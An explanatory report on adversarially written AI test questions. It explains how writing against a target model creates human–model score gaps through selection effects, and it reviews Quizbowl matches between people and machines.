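# How the skill of adversarial question writers confounds comparisons between people and AI

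## What adversarially written tests are and how they are made

An adversarially written test is a set of questions that people write so that an AI model will answer them wrongly but other people can still answer them correctly. Researchers have built such tests for reading comprehension, trivia, pictures, grammar and everyday common sense, and they often report a group of people's score alongside the model's. When the people score higher, it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the skill of the question writers.

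In this report, an item is one question together with its accepted answer. The target model is the model whose answers the writers saw while they worked. The human–model gap is the accuracy of a group of people minus the accuracy of a model on the same items. If people get 90% right and the model gets 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points.

### The writing loop

This invented example is too easy for today's models but short enough to show the steps. A writer drafts the question "Ana puts a coin in a cup and carries the cup to the kitchen. Where is the coin?" The target model correctly answers that the coin is in the kitchen, so the draft is no use, but the writer now suspects that the model always places the coin wherever the cup is. The writer changes the question to "Ana puts a coin in a cup, turns the cup upside down over her bed and carries it to the kitchen. Where is the coin?" The model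 gives the same answer, which is now wrong. Other people then try the question without seeing the writer's answer. The item enters the test if they reply "on the bed", but the builders discard it if several of them object that the coin may have rolled onto the floor.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) formally define the loop for reading comprehension, where every answer is a stretch of text in a given passage. The writer reads a passage, composes a question and highlights the correct answer. The model receives the passage and question and returns its own answer. A program then scores the word overlap between the two answers using a measure called F1, which runs from 0 to 100%. If the score is above 40%, the model wins and the writer tries again. Otherwise, the writer wins and the question is sent for checking. The threshold is deliberately lenient so that "New York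 City" still counts as right where the writer marked "New York". For the data meant for testing, three more people attempted each question, and it was kept if at least one of them gave a matching answer.

Test builders differ in how much they show question writers about the model. Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, showed trivia enthusiasts the model's top five guesses and highlighted the words that most influenced its prediction. In their example, a writer wants a question about Johannes Brahms and begins with a clue that names Karl Ferdinand Pohl. The model immediately answers correctly. The writer notices that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article and replaces the name with a description of Pohl's job as an archivist in Vienna. The model's guess then changes to Chopin.

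*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a test of grammar in 30 languages, used a recent version of the loop. Three professional linguists per language wrote sentences meant to trick models into accepting a faulty sentence or rejecting a correct one. A web application ran each sentence through five models and showed which had erred, and a sentence qualified if it tricked at least two. The linguists were paid only for qualifying sentences, which gave them a reason to submit doubtful ones. To guard against this, the other two linguists for the language reviewed every item without knowing which models had failed it, and a single objection excluded it. This review removed about 17% of the candidates. The builders then selected for difficulty a second time, ranking the remaining sentences by the number of models tricked and keeping the hardest.

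### Writing, filtering and design

Adversarial writing requires a person who reacts to the model's answers. Bartolo and colleagues distinguish it from adversarial filtering, in which builders test one or more models on an existing pool of items and keep the items that the models fail. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) contains a clear example of filtering. Its builders began with factual questions that users often ask, put them to five open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download), and kept only the questions that all five got wrong. They used open-weight models to keep the filter separate from the commercial models they planned to evaluate.

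Filtering questions by whether models miss them takes no insight into a model's weaknesses, but it can find only questions already in the pool. *ARCH-B* (2026), a benchmark on architecture, started with 2,200 automatically generated questions and four screening models. Human reviewers then received the 1,013 questions that at most two models had answered correctly, including 147 that all four had missed. The builders did not assume these 147 were the best questions, since a question that every model misses may be difficult, ambiguous or invalid. A writer who sees the model's answers, by contrast, can follow up a mistake with ten more questions of the same sort.

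Other tests are designed to be hard for machines, but their items aren't chosen by one model's answers. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes a studio that makes small turn-based games on a coloured grid and gives the player no instructions. The games may draw on basic notions such as objects, symmetry and gravity, but they use no language or cultural symbols, and each must differ from existing video games and from the others in the set. Ten members of the public tried each game, and it could enter the test only if at least two of them finished it. When the test launched in March 2026, the leading models scored below 1%. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) gives the aim as "easy for humans, hard for AI". The designers' ideas about machines in general shaped the rules of the games, whereas an adversarial writer tests each draft on a particular model.

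In practice, a test can be of more than one kind. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, first required all three annotators to solve each item independently, then used model results to remove items that had become too easy. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote new elementary questions and kept one as a seed for the test only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so one wrong answer in twenty could be enough. A filter this weak can leave an easy test, and the five best models now get 96% to 98% of the finished items right on a single try. Google DeepMind has since invited the public to write harder, adversarial questions. A contest open until 15 December offers $50,000 worth of merchandise for everyday questions that current models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's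 First Exam to test AI reliability*).

### Why researchers adopted the method

Ordinary tests were saturating, meaning that models scored so close to the top that the tests no longer separated them from each other or from people. By Meta AI's account, researchers needed about 18 years to reach human-level performance on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and about six to pass people on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. GLUE, a set of language tasks, saturated within a year. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and their contributors (2026), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, cite the same problem, with scores above 90% on popular tests, as their reason for building Humanity's Last Exam. The University of Sydney (2026) reports that the exam excluded any question that a leading model could answer.

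High scores could also be misleading, because models often found superficial patterns that went with the right answer in a particular collection of questions. Wallace and colleagues give the example of "martensite", a word that appeared in their trivia collection only when the answer was steel. A model that had learned this association could answer such a question without understanding anything else in it. Automatic methods can disrupt such patterns by swapping words or adding distracting sentences, but their changes are limited in variety and can spoil the question. A person who sees a model relying on a cue can remove it and still leave a sensible question. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) gives a similar reason for using adversarial questions, which is that standard question sets tend to saturate as models exploit superficial patterns.

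The best-known statement of the case is *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), which introduced a web platform for running the loop. Kiela and colleagues argued that models tend to fit the quirks of a fixed test, and that researchers should collect items in rounds, each against the best models of the day. They also argued that worst-case performance deserves more attention than average performance if models are to be used in critical systems. They proposed the validated model error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirm divided by the number of items submitted. If a writer submits 100 items, the model fails 45 and the checkers confirm 35 of those errors, the rate is 35%. For a single writer's items, this is the writer's fooling rate. Across the platform's first four tasks, the validated model error rate ranged from 33% to 44%, which Kiela and colleagues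 took as proof that language processing was "far from solved".

Kiela and colleagues presented the error rate as a concrete measure of how well AI systems do when they interact with people. But in the same paper, they predicted that the rate would depend on who wrote the questions. Crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) had produced a confirmed model error rate below one in ten in the later rounds of an earlier project, and Kiela and colleagues expected a much higher rate from expert linguists. If they were right, the error rate can rise without any change in the model.

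In a keynote abstract printed in *The First Workshop on Dynamic Adversarial Data Collection (DADC)* (2022), Sam Bowman accepted adversarial data collection as a way to gather training data, find out where models fail and compare models live. He denied that it could produce a usable fixed benchmark for future models, arguing that it can skew the mix of questions away from the intended task and can lower the rankings of systems similar to the current best.

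### What goes into the score

A confound is a factor that affects an outcome and varies together with the factor being studied, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. If coffee drinkers also smoke more, a researcher who never asks about smoking may blame coffee for lung disease. On an adversarially written test, the factor being studied is whether the answerer is a person or a model. But the question writers also spent hours looking for the model's mistakes and not for people's, and the comparison alone cannot separate the two factors. Suppose two teams each write 100 items against the same model, and people get 90% right on both sets. If the model gets 40% on one set and 75% on the other, the gap between people and the same model is 50 points on the first set and 15 on the second.

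The result depends on at least six things: the model's ability, the writers' skill, their knowledge of the model, the number of attempts, how the questions are checked, and which people the model is compared with.

A model's ability does affect how often writers beat it. Bartolo and colleagues kept the task and the pay the same and changed the model, and their writers beat the weakest of three models 59.4% of the time, the next 47.1% and the strongest 44.0%. But the writers also spent more time on the stronger models. A writing task of up to five questions took 552 seconds on average against the weakest model, and 722 and 686 seconds against the other two. With a fixed time limit, writers might have beaten the stronger models even less often.

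The effect of the writers' skill is harder to isolate. On Dynabench, the highest error rate, 43.9%, came from the hate speech task, where the organisers had hired and trained analysts instead of using crowdworkers. The training may have raised the rate, but the target models and interfaces also differed between tasks, and Kiela and colleagues warn that the rates may not be comparable.

Writers can learn about the model by practicing on it. The 2022 competition described in the DADC Workshop's *The DADC Shared Task* (2022) let teams question the target model as often as they liked from test accounts before submitting 100 official items. It ranked teams by validated error rate. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022) drew on their experience as entrants to recommend such dry runs, which can give writers a first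 idea of the model's weaknesses, such as losing track of what a pronoun refers to.

Under the same rules, teams could not withdraw an official item, so every official failure counted against them, but the rate leaves out failures from practice. *Human-Adversarial Visual Question Answering* (2021) set the effort more directly. Its question writers, who asked about photographs, could finish with an image once they had fooled the model or tried at least ten questions, and could skip an image after three failures.

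The rule for checking items can greatly change which ones are kept. Suppose 60% of people would answer an item correctly, and three people check it independently. Under the rule in *Beat the AI*, where one success in three is enough, the item passes with probability 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Under the unanimity rule of *HumanSightBench*, it passes with probability 0.6³, or about 22%. The unanimity rule therefore removes most of the items that many people would get wrong, which raises the human score on the remaining items.

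The human–model gap can also change depending on which people answer the items, even if the items, the writers and the model stay the same. Bartolo and colleagues took their human figure from the non-expert checkers, whose F1 score fell from 78.5% on the items written against the weakest model to 73.7% on those written against the strongest. The rules of the 2022 competition instead define a valid item as one that "a sufficiently well-trained human" answers correctly.

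## Why a search for a model's failures produces a gap even between equals

A person and a model that are equally good at a subject can score 90% and 0% on the same test of it. This happens if the test's builders keep only questions that the model failed. It is a selection effect, meaning a difference in scores that arises because the builders chose items by their outcome. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

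1. A person and a model make some of their mistakes on different questions.
2. A writer or a filter can find questions that the model gets wrong.
3. The builders keep those questions and discard the rest.
4. Therefore people can outscore the model on the finished test, whichever of them is better at the subject as a whole.

None of the premises mentions the model's overall ability. The model only has to make some mistakes that people don't.

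### Do people and models fail on different questions?

*HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models and 100 people online on 960 questions about images, sampled at random from ten existing tests without searching for failures. The best model, Gemini-3.8-Flash, got 93.5% right. People who read the question first and then looked at the image for as long as they liked got 81.0%. But the model missed 28 questions that the majority of people answered correctly. Someone who built a test from only those 28 could report a score of 100% for the human majority and 0% for the model. Each majority is drawn from only four to nine people, so in a larger study the majority might get a few of the 28 wrong.

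Finding a model's mistakes depends mostly on effort. Bowman points out in *Why Adversarially-Collected Test Sets Don't Work as Benchmarks* that a target model scores zero by design on a test built from its mistakes, as long as it makes an error on some possible input. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), which introduced the exam of that name, records over 70,000 attempts to write questions that a panel of leading models could not answer. About 13,000, or nearly one in five, succeeded. A search can also single out one model. *Selective Adversarial Attacks on LLM Benchmarks* (2025) found that small changes that leave a question valid can sharply lower one model's score without affecting others.

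### A worked example

Suppose a person and a model each answer 900 of a field's 1,000 questions correctly. Suppose also that their failures are independent, meaning the person is equally likely to miss a question whether or not the model missed it. Then both answer the same 810 questions correctly, only the person answers another 90, only the model answers a different 90, and both miss the remaining 10.

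A builder now keeps only the 100 questions that the model missed. The person answers 90 of these and the model none, so the gap is 90 points, although the two are equally good at the field. A writer who drafted questions at random would need about ten drafts for each one kept, because the model fails one question in ten. A skilled writer would need fewer drafts, but the scores could be the same.

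The gap remains even when the model is better than the person. Suppose the model answers 99% of the field's questions correctly and the person only 80%, again with independent failures. On the questions that the model missed, the person scores 80% and the model 0%. Because the model is better, the question writer has to draft an average of a hundred questions for each one kept, instead of ten, but a table of scores doesn't include the number of drafts.

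Real failures usually overlap more than independence implies, because some questions are hard for everybody. This overlap limits how large a gap the builder can produce. The table shows the earlier example, in which the person and the model each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and varies only the number that both miss.

| Questions both miss | Person's score on the model's failures | Random drafts needed per question that only the model misses |
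|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 10 |
| 10 (independent failures) | 90% | 11 |
| 50 | 50% | 20 |
| 100 (fully shared failures) | 0% | No such question exists |

In the last row, the person misses every question that the model misses. None of those questions would pass the human check, so nobody could build an adversarial test from this field.

Real cases tend to lie between independent and fully shared failures. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compared people and models on 160 problems of abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation for an observation). People got 78.8% right overall. They got 82.5% on the problems that the model DeepSeek-R1 solved, but only 47.8% on those it failed, slightly worse than guessing. These figures imply that R1 solved about 89% of the problems, beating people by about ten points. If a benchmark builder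 kept only the 17 or so problems that R1 failed, people would lead by 48 points. A strict human check would throw out many of the 17, because so many people got them wrong too.

### Reversing the target

The same procedure works against people. If the builder in the worked example keeps the 100 questions that the person missed, the person scores 0% and the model scores 90%. Bowman concludes that if a method can produce the result that some people have no competence at all in a language task, its absolute scores are uninformative. Researchers have written tests to mislead people, but they have written far more to mislead models.

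Kang and colleagues' data could be used to build either kind of test. Each of their 20 models, even the weak ones, correctly answered between 32 and 71 questions that the human majority missed. On 18 questions, all eleven stronger models were right and at most half of the people were. Nine of the 18 came from V*, a test of finding small details in large images. The participants could not zoom in, which may explain many of their errors. A test made of those 18 questions would show the models far ahead, and its builder might wrongly conclude that people cannot see fine detail.

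Vision researchers have already had a dispute of this kind. Ullman, Assif and colleagues (2016) cropped and blurred photographs in small steps until most people could no longer name the object. At that point, one further small reduction lowered the share of people who recognised it by 71 percentage points on average, but lowered recognition by machine vision programs by only 14 points. Ullman and colleagues concluded that human vision relies on features and processes that the programs lacked, but they had picked the images at exactly the point where human recognition collapsed.

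Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020), in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*, repeated the search using a neural network instead of people. They reduced the same photographs until the network failed, and the final reduction lowered its confidence in the right answer by 99 points. An earlier study had found that people showed only a small drop on images chosen by a machine search. Funke and colleagues note that, by the original reasoning, people must therefore lack something critical for recognition, which they call "an obviously overreaching conclusion". Their network was not one of the programs in the original study, so the rise from 14 to 99 points does not measure the effect of selection alone. The result does show that a machine can also have a sharp drop when researchers look for it.

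### Asking the same model again

The score of 0% covers only the answers the builders saw during the search. A language model can answer the same question differently on another run, so the target model may do better on a retest, by an amount that depends on why it failed.

A model might add up a column of figures correctly nine times out of ten and get the sum wrong on the tenth. It might also have learned the wrong date for a treaty and give that date every time. A test builder who asks each question only once can't tell the occasional mistake from the consistent one, and keeps both questions.

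To calculate the retest score, let q be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, and suppose q varies between questions according to a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to q^(α−1) × (1−q)^(β−1), where α and β are parameters, and the average of q is α/(α+β). Most questions have a q near the average if α and β are large, and close to 0 or 1 if they are small.

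A question survives the filter only if the model fails it, which happens with probability 1−q. Multiplying the density by 1−q raises the exponent of that factor by one, so the surviving questions follow Beta(α, β+1) and the expected retest score is α/(α+β+1). *More Bang for the Buck* (2026), which studies how to spend a fixed budget of attempts, gives the general rule that problems still unsolved after n tries follow Beta(α, β+n), with mean α/(α+β+n).

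The table applies this rule to three models that all answer 90% of the field correctly on average.

| Distribution of q | Typical failure | Retest score after one failure | Retest score after four failures in a row | Random drafts per question failed four times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(9, 1) | Chance slip | 82% | 64% | 715 |
| Beta(0.9, 0.1) | Some of each | 45% | 18% | 34 |
| Beta(0.09, 0.01) | Stable failure | 8% | 2% | 12 |

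Under Beta(9, 1), the model has a better than even chance of answering correctly on 99.8% of the questions. Most of its failures are bad luck, so it scores 82% when it retries the failed questions, not far below its usual 90%. Under Beta(0.09, 0.01), the model is almost always right on about nine questions in ten and almost always wrong on the rest. If it fails a question once, it will usually fail it again, so its retest score is only 8%. In every case, the model's original score on the failed questions is 0%.

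Repeating each question during the search helps builders find the stable failures. A random search needs 715 drafts to find one question that the model fails four times in a row if most of its failures are slips, but only 12 if most are stable.

Researchers use the Beta distribution because it describes real models fairly well. *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (2024) found that the distribution closely reproduces how several language models' success rates rise with repeated attempts. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) fits a separate Beta distribution to each model's results on 57 problems, then uses observed successes and failures to update the estimate for each problem.

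Evidence also suggests that some failures are stable. If a model had at least a modest chance of answering every question correctly, its failures would disappear very quickly as it kept trying. On some benchmarks they decline much more slowly, following a power law. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) proves that this can happen only if the benchmark includes enough questions on which the model's chance of success is close to zero.

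Humanity's Last Exam allows a rough retest, because its builders later scored the models they had used to filter questions. GPT-4o got 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The paper calls the low scores "partially by design" and attributes the correct answers to random variation in the models' output. The scores are consistent with mostly stable failures, but they don't show how stable those failures are, since these models might have failed most questions of this difficulty even without a filter. The filter could also admit a multiple-choice question that one model on the panel had answered correctly, and about a quarter of the exam is multiple choice.

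Slips seem to be more common on Humanity's First Exam, where a single wrong answer could qualify a question. Kelly and colleagues report that the five best models, given repeated tries, succeeded on every family of related questions, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to be right every time. The filter and the final evaluation did not use exactly the same models, so this is not a clean retest either.

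### Existence and frequency

An adversarial item that people have properly checked proves that there is a question people can answer and the model got wrong at least once. If the model fails it repeatedly, the item also proves that the model has a lasting weakness. Neither result measures how common such questions are.

Suppose model A fails one question in ten and model B fails one in ten thousand. A team could build a 500-question test for each model by drafting questions at random and keeping only those the model fails. This would take about 5,000 drafts for model A and five million for model B. Each model would score 0% on its own test, and if people can answer 90% of the kept questions, they would lead the model by 90 points on both tests. Anyone who read the scores as failure rates would think the models equally bad, although A fails a thousand times as often as B.

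The writers' fooling rate counts unsuccessful attempts too, but it would give the missing frequency only if the writers drafted questions at random, and good writers don't. If the writer who noticed that the model mishandled an upturned cup submits 50 more questions about upturned cups and 45 fool the model, the fooling rate is 90%. That rate reflects the model's trouble with upturned cups and the writer's skill at spotting a weakness, but the model might still answer 99% of everyday questions correctly.

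Estimating how often models fail on questions that people find easy requires a sample that nobody selected by the models' answers. In the sample of Kang and colleagues, at least 85% of people correctly answered 518 of the 960 questions. All eleven of the stronger models solved 261 of these easy questions, and only two, or about 0.4% of the 518, were missed by nine or more of the models. This estimate applies to the ten source tests and to a format with only two answer choices, where guessing helps. Although such questions were rare in this sample, a determined writer could study the two and produce hundreds like them.

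Bowman rejects adversarial test sets as fixed benchmarks. He recommends a slower method, in which researchers decide which abilities and subjects matter, hire careful workers to collect a representative sample of questions, and validate each question thoroughly. He thinks adversarial writing can help with the first step.

### Does human checking solve the problem?

Defenders of these tests can reply that other people check every item. They can argue that if the checkers confirm the question writer's answer, the model was wrong, so the gap cannot be an artefact.

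Checking is useful because a model can also "fail" a question whose official answer is wrong. Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, filtered existing tests with 18 different models. On the two tests that recorded several people's judgements of each item, people agreed less about the items left by stronger filtering models. Some of those items may have been hard, and others ambiguous or mislabelled. Without a check, builders would count all of them against the model.

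But the check comes after the search, so it can't undo the selection. Humanity's Last Exam, for example, sent questions to expert reviewers only after the models had failed them. The reviewers could remove bad questions but not restore good ones that the models had answered correctly. In the worked example, a perfect check would remove the 10 questions that the person also missed. On the 90 sound questions left, the person would score 100% and the model 0%, so the gap would grow from 90 to 100 points.

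The check also raises the human score, and collecting fresh answers from everyone would remove only part of that increase. Suppose the share of people who can answer each question follows the same Beta distribution as the model's chance of success, but varies independently of it. The builder keeps the questions that the model failed once and one human checker answered correctly. By the same reasoning as before, a success adds one to α, so new people should score (α+1)/(α+β+1). With Beta(9, 1), the expected scores are 91% for new people and 82% for the model on a retest. With Beta(0.9, 0.1), they are 95% and 45%, and with Beta(0.09, 0.01), they are 99% and 8%. The expected gap is 9, 50 or 91 points, even though people and the model both average 90% on the whole field.

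### Are worst cases what matters?

Another defence, which Kiela and colleagues gave for Dynabench, is that worst cases matter more than averages in critical systems. Kelly and colleagues add that people need high confidence that a model will complete automated, urgent or critical work without failing.

This defence is strongest when someone else is also searching for the model's failures. If a model approves refunds for a shop, a fraudster who finds a wording that always gets a false claim approved can use it a thousand times, however rare that wording is among honest customers. The shop therefore needs proof that such a wording exists, and adversarial writers look for it before a fraudster does. An unstable failure, such as a wording that works once in a hundred tries, is harder to exploit.

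When nobody is trying to make the model fail, the shop needs to know how often it fails. If the model handles 10,000 honest requests a day and one in a thousand triggers a mistake, the shop will see about ten mistakes a day. If one in a million does, it will see about one every hundred days. An adversarial test could give the same result in both cases. Bowman also warns that understating what models can do may backfire, because companies that find they can't trust researchers' assessments of a system's ability may stop listening to the researchers' other concerns.

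Even where the worst case is the right measure, the model's worst case describes only the model. Suppose a team spends a month looking for wordings that deceive the refund model, then shows those wordings to a clerk, who rejects them all. The team has compared the model's worst case with the clerk's performance on wordings that nobody designed to fool a clerk. Somebody should spend a month trying to deceive the clerk before the shop decides that the clerk is harder to cheat.

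## Quiz matches between people and machines on ordinary and adversarial questions

Quiz matches are one of the few settings in which the same machine has played strong human opponents on both ordinary and adversarial questions. The game is Quizbowl, an academic competition between schools and universities. A moderator reads a question aloud to two teams, and any player may buzz in before the moderator finishes. Under the rules in *AI, Take the Wheel*, a correct answer earns ten points, while a wrong answer given by interrupting loses five and bars the player's team from answering that question again.

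Every question is a paragraph of clues to a single answer, ordered from hardest to easiest. Wallace and colleagues give an example whose answer is *Madama Butterfly*. It begins with the aria "Un Bel Di", then covers the characters and plot, and ends by asking for the Puccini opera about an American lieutenant and Cio-Cio San. An opera lover can interrupt during the first sentence rather than wait for the last, as a casual listener must.

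Writers order the clues in a quiz question from hardest to easiest for people. Few people remember the arias of every opera, but a program that searches Wikipedia and old quiz questions can match the words "Un Bel Di" at once. Ordinary questions therefore tend to open with clues that suit a machine, even though their writers did not have machines in mind.

The Tokyo company Studio Ousia built the system that played both kinds of match. *Studio Ousia's Quiz Bowl Question Answering System* (Yamada, Tamaki and colleagues, 2018) describes how the system combined two neural networks with search methods that compared a question's words with Wikipedia and with earlier quiz questions. On ordinary questions held back from its training, the system answered correctly 56% of the time after one sentence, 88% after three and 97% by the end of the question.

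The buzzer turns small differences in speed into large differences in score. Suppose a team and a machine can both answer all forty questions of a match by the final clue, but the team always recognises the answer one clue sooner. The team would win the match 400 to 0, even though both would score 100% on a written test.

### Rewriting a question to delay the machine

A writer can help people win just by delaying the machine's correct answer. The interface that Wallace and colleagues built showed writers the system's guesses and how far into the question it first got the answer right. When the target was a search system, the interface also highlighted words that matched the system's stored texts. When the target was a neural network, the interface chose which words to highlight by estimating how much the network's output would change without each one. If f is the output and v is the list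 of numbers that represents the word, the estimate is (∂f/∂v) · v.

In the question about Johannes Brahms, removing Karl Ferdinand Pohl's name made the system fail for only one sentence. The next sentence described how the composer turned a theme Pohl had given him into "Variations on a Theme by Haydn" during a summer in Tutzing, and the system identified Brahms from the title. The writer then replaced the title with the original German, "Variationen über ein Thema von Haydn", and the system failed again. Someone who knows the piece will probably recognise it in either language.

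Writers also learned about the system's training data from the interface. Several said it was most useful for exposing stock clues, which question writers use again and again. One writer mentioned Kraków becoming a free city in a question about the Congress of Vienna, and realised how common the clue was only when the system recognised it immediately.

In all, 115 people wrote 1,213 questions, 807 of them against the search system and 406 against a neural network. The writers had no time limit. They could also give up and submit a question that had not fooled the target, so the target could score above zero, which a strict filter would have prevented.

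Wallace and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100 questions by the methods the writers used. Some questions used more than one method. Paraphrases appeared in 38%, clues missing from the system's usual sources in 26%, and multi-step reasoning in 25%. One multi-step question asked for the man whose memorial was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the system answered Martin Luther King Jr.

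### Were the questions harder for people too?

Wallace and colleagues mixed sixty adversarial questions with sixty from a national high school championship, balanced by subject, and read them to current and former college players. The players got 89.7% of the adversarial questions right and 84.2% of the ordinary ones. This difference could easily be due to chance, since a difference at least this large would turn up about 16% of the time if the two sets were equally easy (p = 0.16).

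The players also interrupted the adversarial questions earlier, with 41.6% of the text still unread on average, compared with 28.3% for the ordinary questions. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0047). Adversarial questions were also shorter, at about 107 words compared with 134. If the sixty questions in the trial were of typical length, players heard roughly 63 words of an adversarial question before interrupting, and 96 words of an ordinary one.

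The adversarial questions were therefore no harder for these players than the ordinary ones, and perhaps easier. Part of the difference may come from the choice of ordinary questions, since a national championship has to separate the country's best school teams. Still, an adversarial match could differ from an ordinary one both because the machine would do worse and because people might answer sooner.

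### The two matches

Studio Ousia's system played its match on ordinary questions at a machine learning conference in 2017. QANTA's *Competitions*, a history by the University of Maryland group that runs these events, dates the match on adversarial questions to June 2018. The question writers had practised on a simpler search system, and the group calls Studio Ousia's "a different, stronger system".

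| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Ordinary | Forty, written against the search system |
| Machine | Studio Ousia | Studio Ousia |
| Human team | Six top quiz experts | A different team of national-level players |
| People's points | 200 | 300 |
| Machine's points | 475 | 30 |
| Machine's share of all points | 70% | 9% |

Luck on individual questions can hardly explain the 2018 score, even though the match had only 40 questions. At ten points per question, and ignoring penalties, the people answered 30 questions correctly and the machine answered three. If each side had been equally likely to win each of those 33 questions, less than one match in a million would have ended with the machine winning three or fewer.

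The number of teams is a bigger problem. Wallace and colleagues call the two teams comparable, but each played only one of the matches, and results depend on the opponent. In the ordinary matches listed by *Quizbowl* (2019), an early version of the Maryland group's own system tied with a team of tournament organisers in 2015, and a redesigned version later won by only 260 to 215. A high school team beat an early version of Studio Ousia's system in 2016. Even with fixed opponents, one result can mislead. *Can AI and People Play Nice?* (Carroll, 2026) describes a 2019 match that four *Jeopardy!* champions won by 190 to 160. One of them, Roger Craig, thinks they would have won about 60% of repeated matches.

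In a larger event, seven human teams, ranging from high school players to national champions, played several machines on more than 400 questions written to fool the neural network. The human teams won every match, although some of the weaker ones had close games. Because seven teams took part, the result is less likely to be due to one exceptional team.

The best test of the questions would have the same team play the same machine on both kinds in random order. Wallace and colleagues' separate experiments come close. In the trial, the same players did about equally well on both sets. Given complete questions, a neural network that the writers had never targeted answered 54.1% of the ordinary ones correctly but only 32.4% of those written against the search system. Both experiments agree with the matches, though the network's accuracy fell much less than Studio Ousia's share of the points.

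The reversal is strong evidence that question writers can change which side wins. The adversarial writers kept the format and chose answers about as common in the training data as those of ordinary questions. By changing the clues, they made strong systems fail without making the game harder for people. Neither score is a neutral measure of who is better at trivia, because the 475–200 match used questions whose early clues tend to suit machines, and the 300–30 match used questions whose writers had looked for clues that a machine could not use.

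The evidence about the machine is narrower. Studio Ousia's success on ordinary questions seems to have depended heavily on familiar names and phrases, which a writer could remove by translating a title or describing a person instead of naming them. The writers exposed this weakness without seeing the Studio Ousia system's answers, so it was not unique to the system they wrote against. But both systems used text search, which makes a shared weakness less surprising. When a clue was missing from the Studio Ousia system's sources, the failure shows only that the system lacked a fact and is not evidence of misunderstanding.

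### Prizes for the gap

In 2018, organisers gave prizes for questions read at the live matches. A later competition based its prizes on the gap between people and models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, recruited five expert trivia writers, who produced 399 short questions for a test called AdvQA. They wrote the questions in spring 2023 against two small language models, DistilBERT and T5, and two search systems. A writer chose a Wikipedia page as the answer and watched which sentences the search systems found. If the answer ranked first, the writer rephrased the question.

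The three best sets of questions earned $500, $250 and $100. The organisers ranked them by AdvScore, which rewards both a large gap between skilled people and skilled models and questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones. They could calculate the score only after people had played, so writers could not win by stumping the machines with questions nobody could answer.

Eight teams of three or four trivia experts then played against the machines and gave 780 responses. An editor cut some of the 399 questions and others were dropped because players objected to them, which left 182. Removing questions after people have played them can also raise the human score, because players are more likely to object to a question they got wrong.

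Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber (2024), in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge*, almost certainly describe the same competition, so the two papers should not count as independent evidence. Both report 399 questions, eight human teams and the same target models, and both print the same question about the Gilbert Islands. But Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber count 12 teams of question writers, with college students among the volunteers, and 184 edited questions.

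Their prize formulas differ too. Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber's formula adds a reward for variety in how hard people find the questions. As printed, it also uses the absolute difference between a question's difficulty for people and for machines. A question that was easy for machines and hard for people would therefore earn as much as the reverse, which the organisers are unlikely to have wanted.

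Even with these prizes, only 90 of the 184 edited questions had the intended effect of defeating every machine but not every human team. Another 73 defeated everyone, 8 defeated every human team but not every machine, and 13 defeated only some of each. The machine results are not quite consistent, however. The paper lists ChatGPT among the four machines and gives its accuracy as 40%, but if all four had failed 163 of the 184 questions, none could have got more than about 11% right. The figures must cover different questions or different machines.

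### Knowing when to interrupt

By the next set of Quizbowl matches, language models had replaced the specialised quiz systems. For *GRACE* (Sung, Fleisig and colleagues, 2025), six writers and ten editors produced 243 new questions designed to mislead GPT-3.5. The model's guess had to stay wrong until at least the second-to-last sentence of each question, and the organisers encouraged clues that made it confidently wrong. Seventeen human teams and three models (GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Mistral-7b-Instruct) then played 93 matches, 55 of them between people and a model.

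The top quarter of human teams had more than twice the best model's rate of correct interruptions. But the models were more accurate than people when buzzing didn't count. People did better in the matches because they were better at judging when they knew the answer. They can therefore beat models in a live match but lose to them on a written test with the same questions.

Part of the human advantage may come from how the organisers set up the models. They used ordinary questions, on which early confidence is more often justified, to set the confidence threshold at which each model would interrupt, but tested the models on questions whose writers had looked for misleading early clues. They also computed the models' interruptions in advance, so the models could not become more cautious after being misled a few times, as people could. A higher threshold, tuned on adversarial questions, might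 have narrowed the gap.

### Questions for mixed teams

In June 2025, the organisers put people and machines on the same side in tournaments reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026). The tournaments involved 23 experienced players in nine teams, 16 AI agents and 24 games. Each team chose two agents as teammates. When a team won an ordinary buzzer question, it received a three-part bonus question. For each part, the people first agreed on an answer without the agents, then saw the agents' answers and gave a final one.

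The writers also now had to make bonus questions that were hard for people or agents alone, but where the strengths of one were meant to cover the weaknesses of the other. People tend to struggle with precise facts and links between distant subjects, while the agents had more trouble with cultural references and indirect descriptions. In one question from QANTA's *2025 Competition Results*, which described themes and rhythms in Clara Schumann's music, the agents confidently guessed Liszt or Chopin, while people often waited for more clues.

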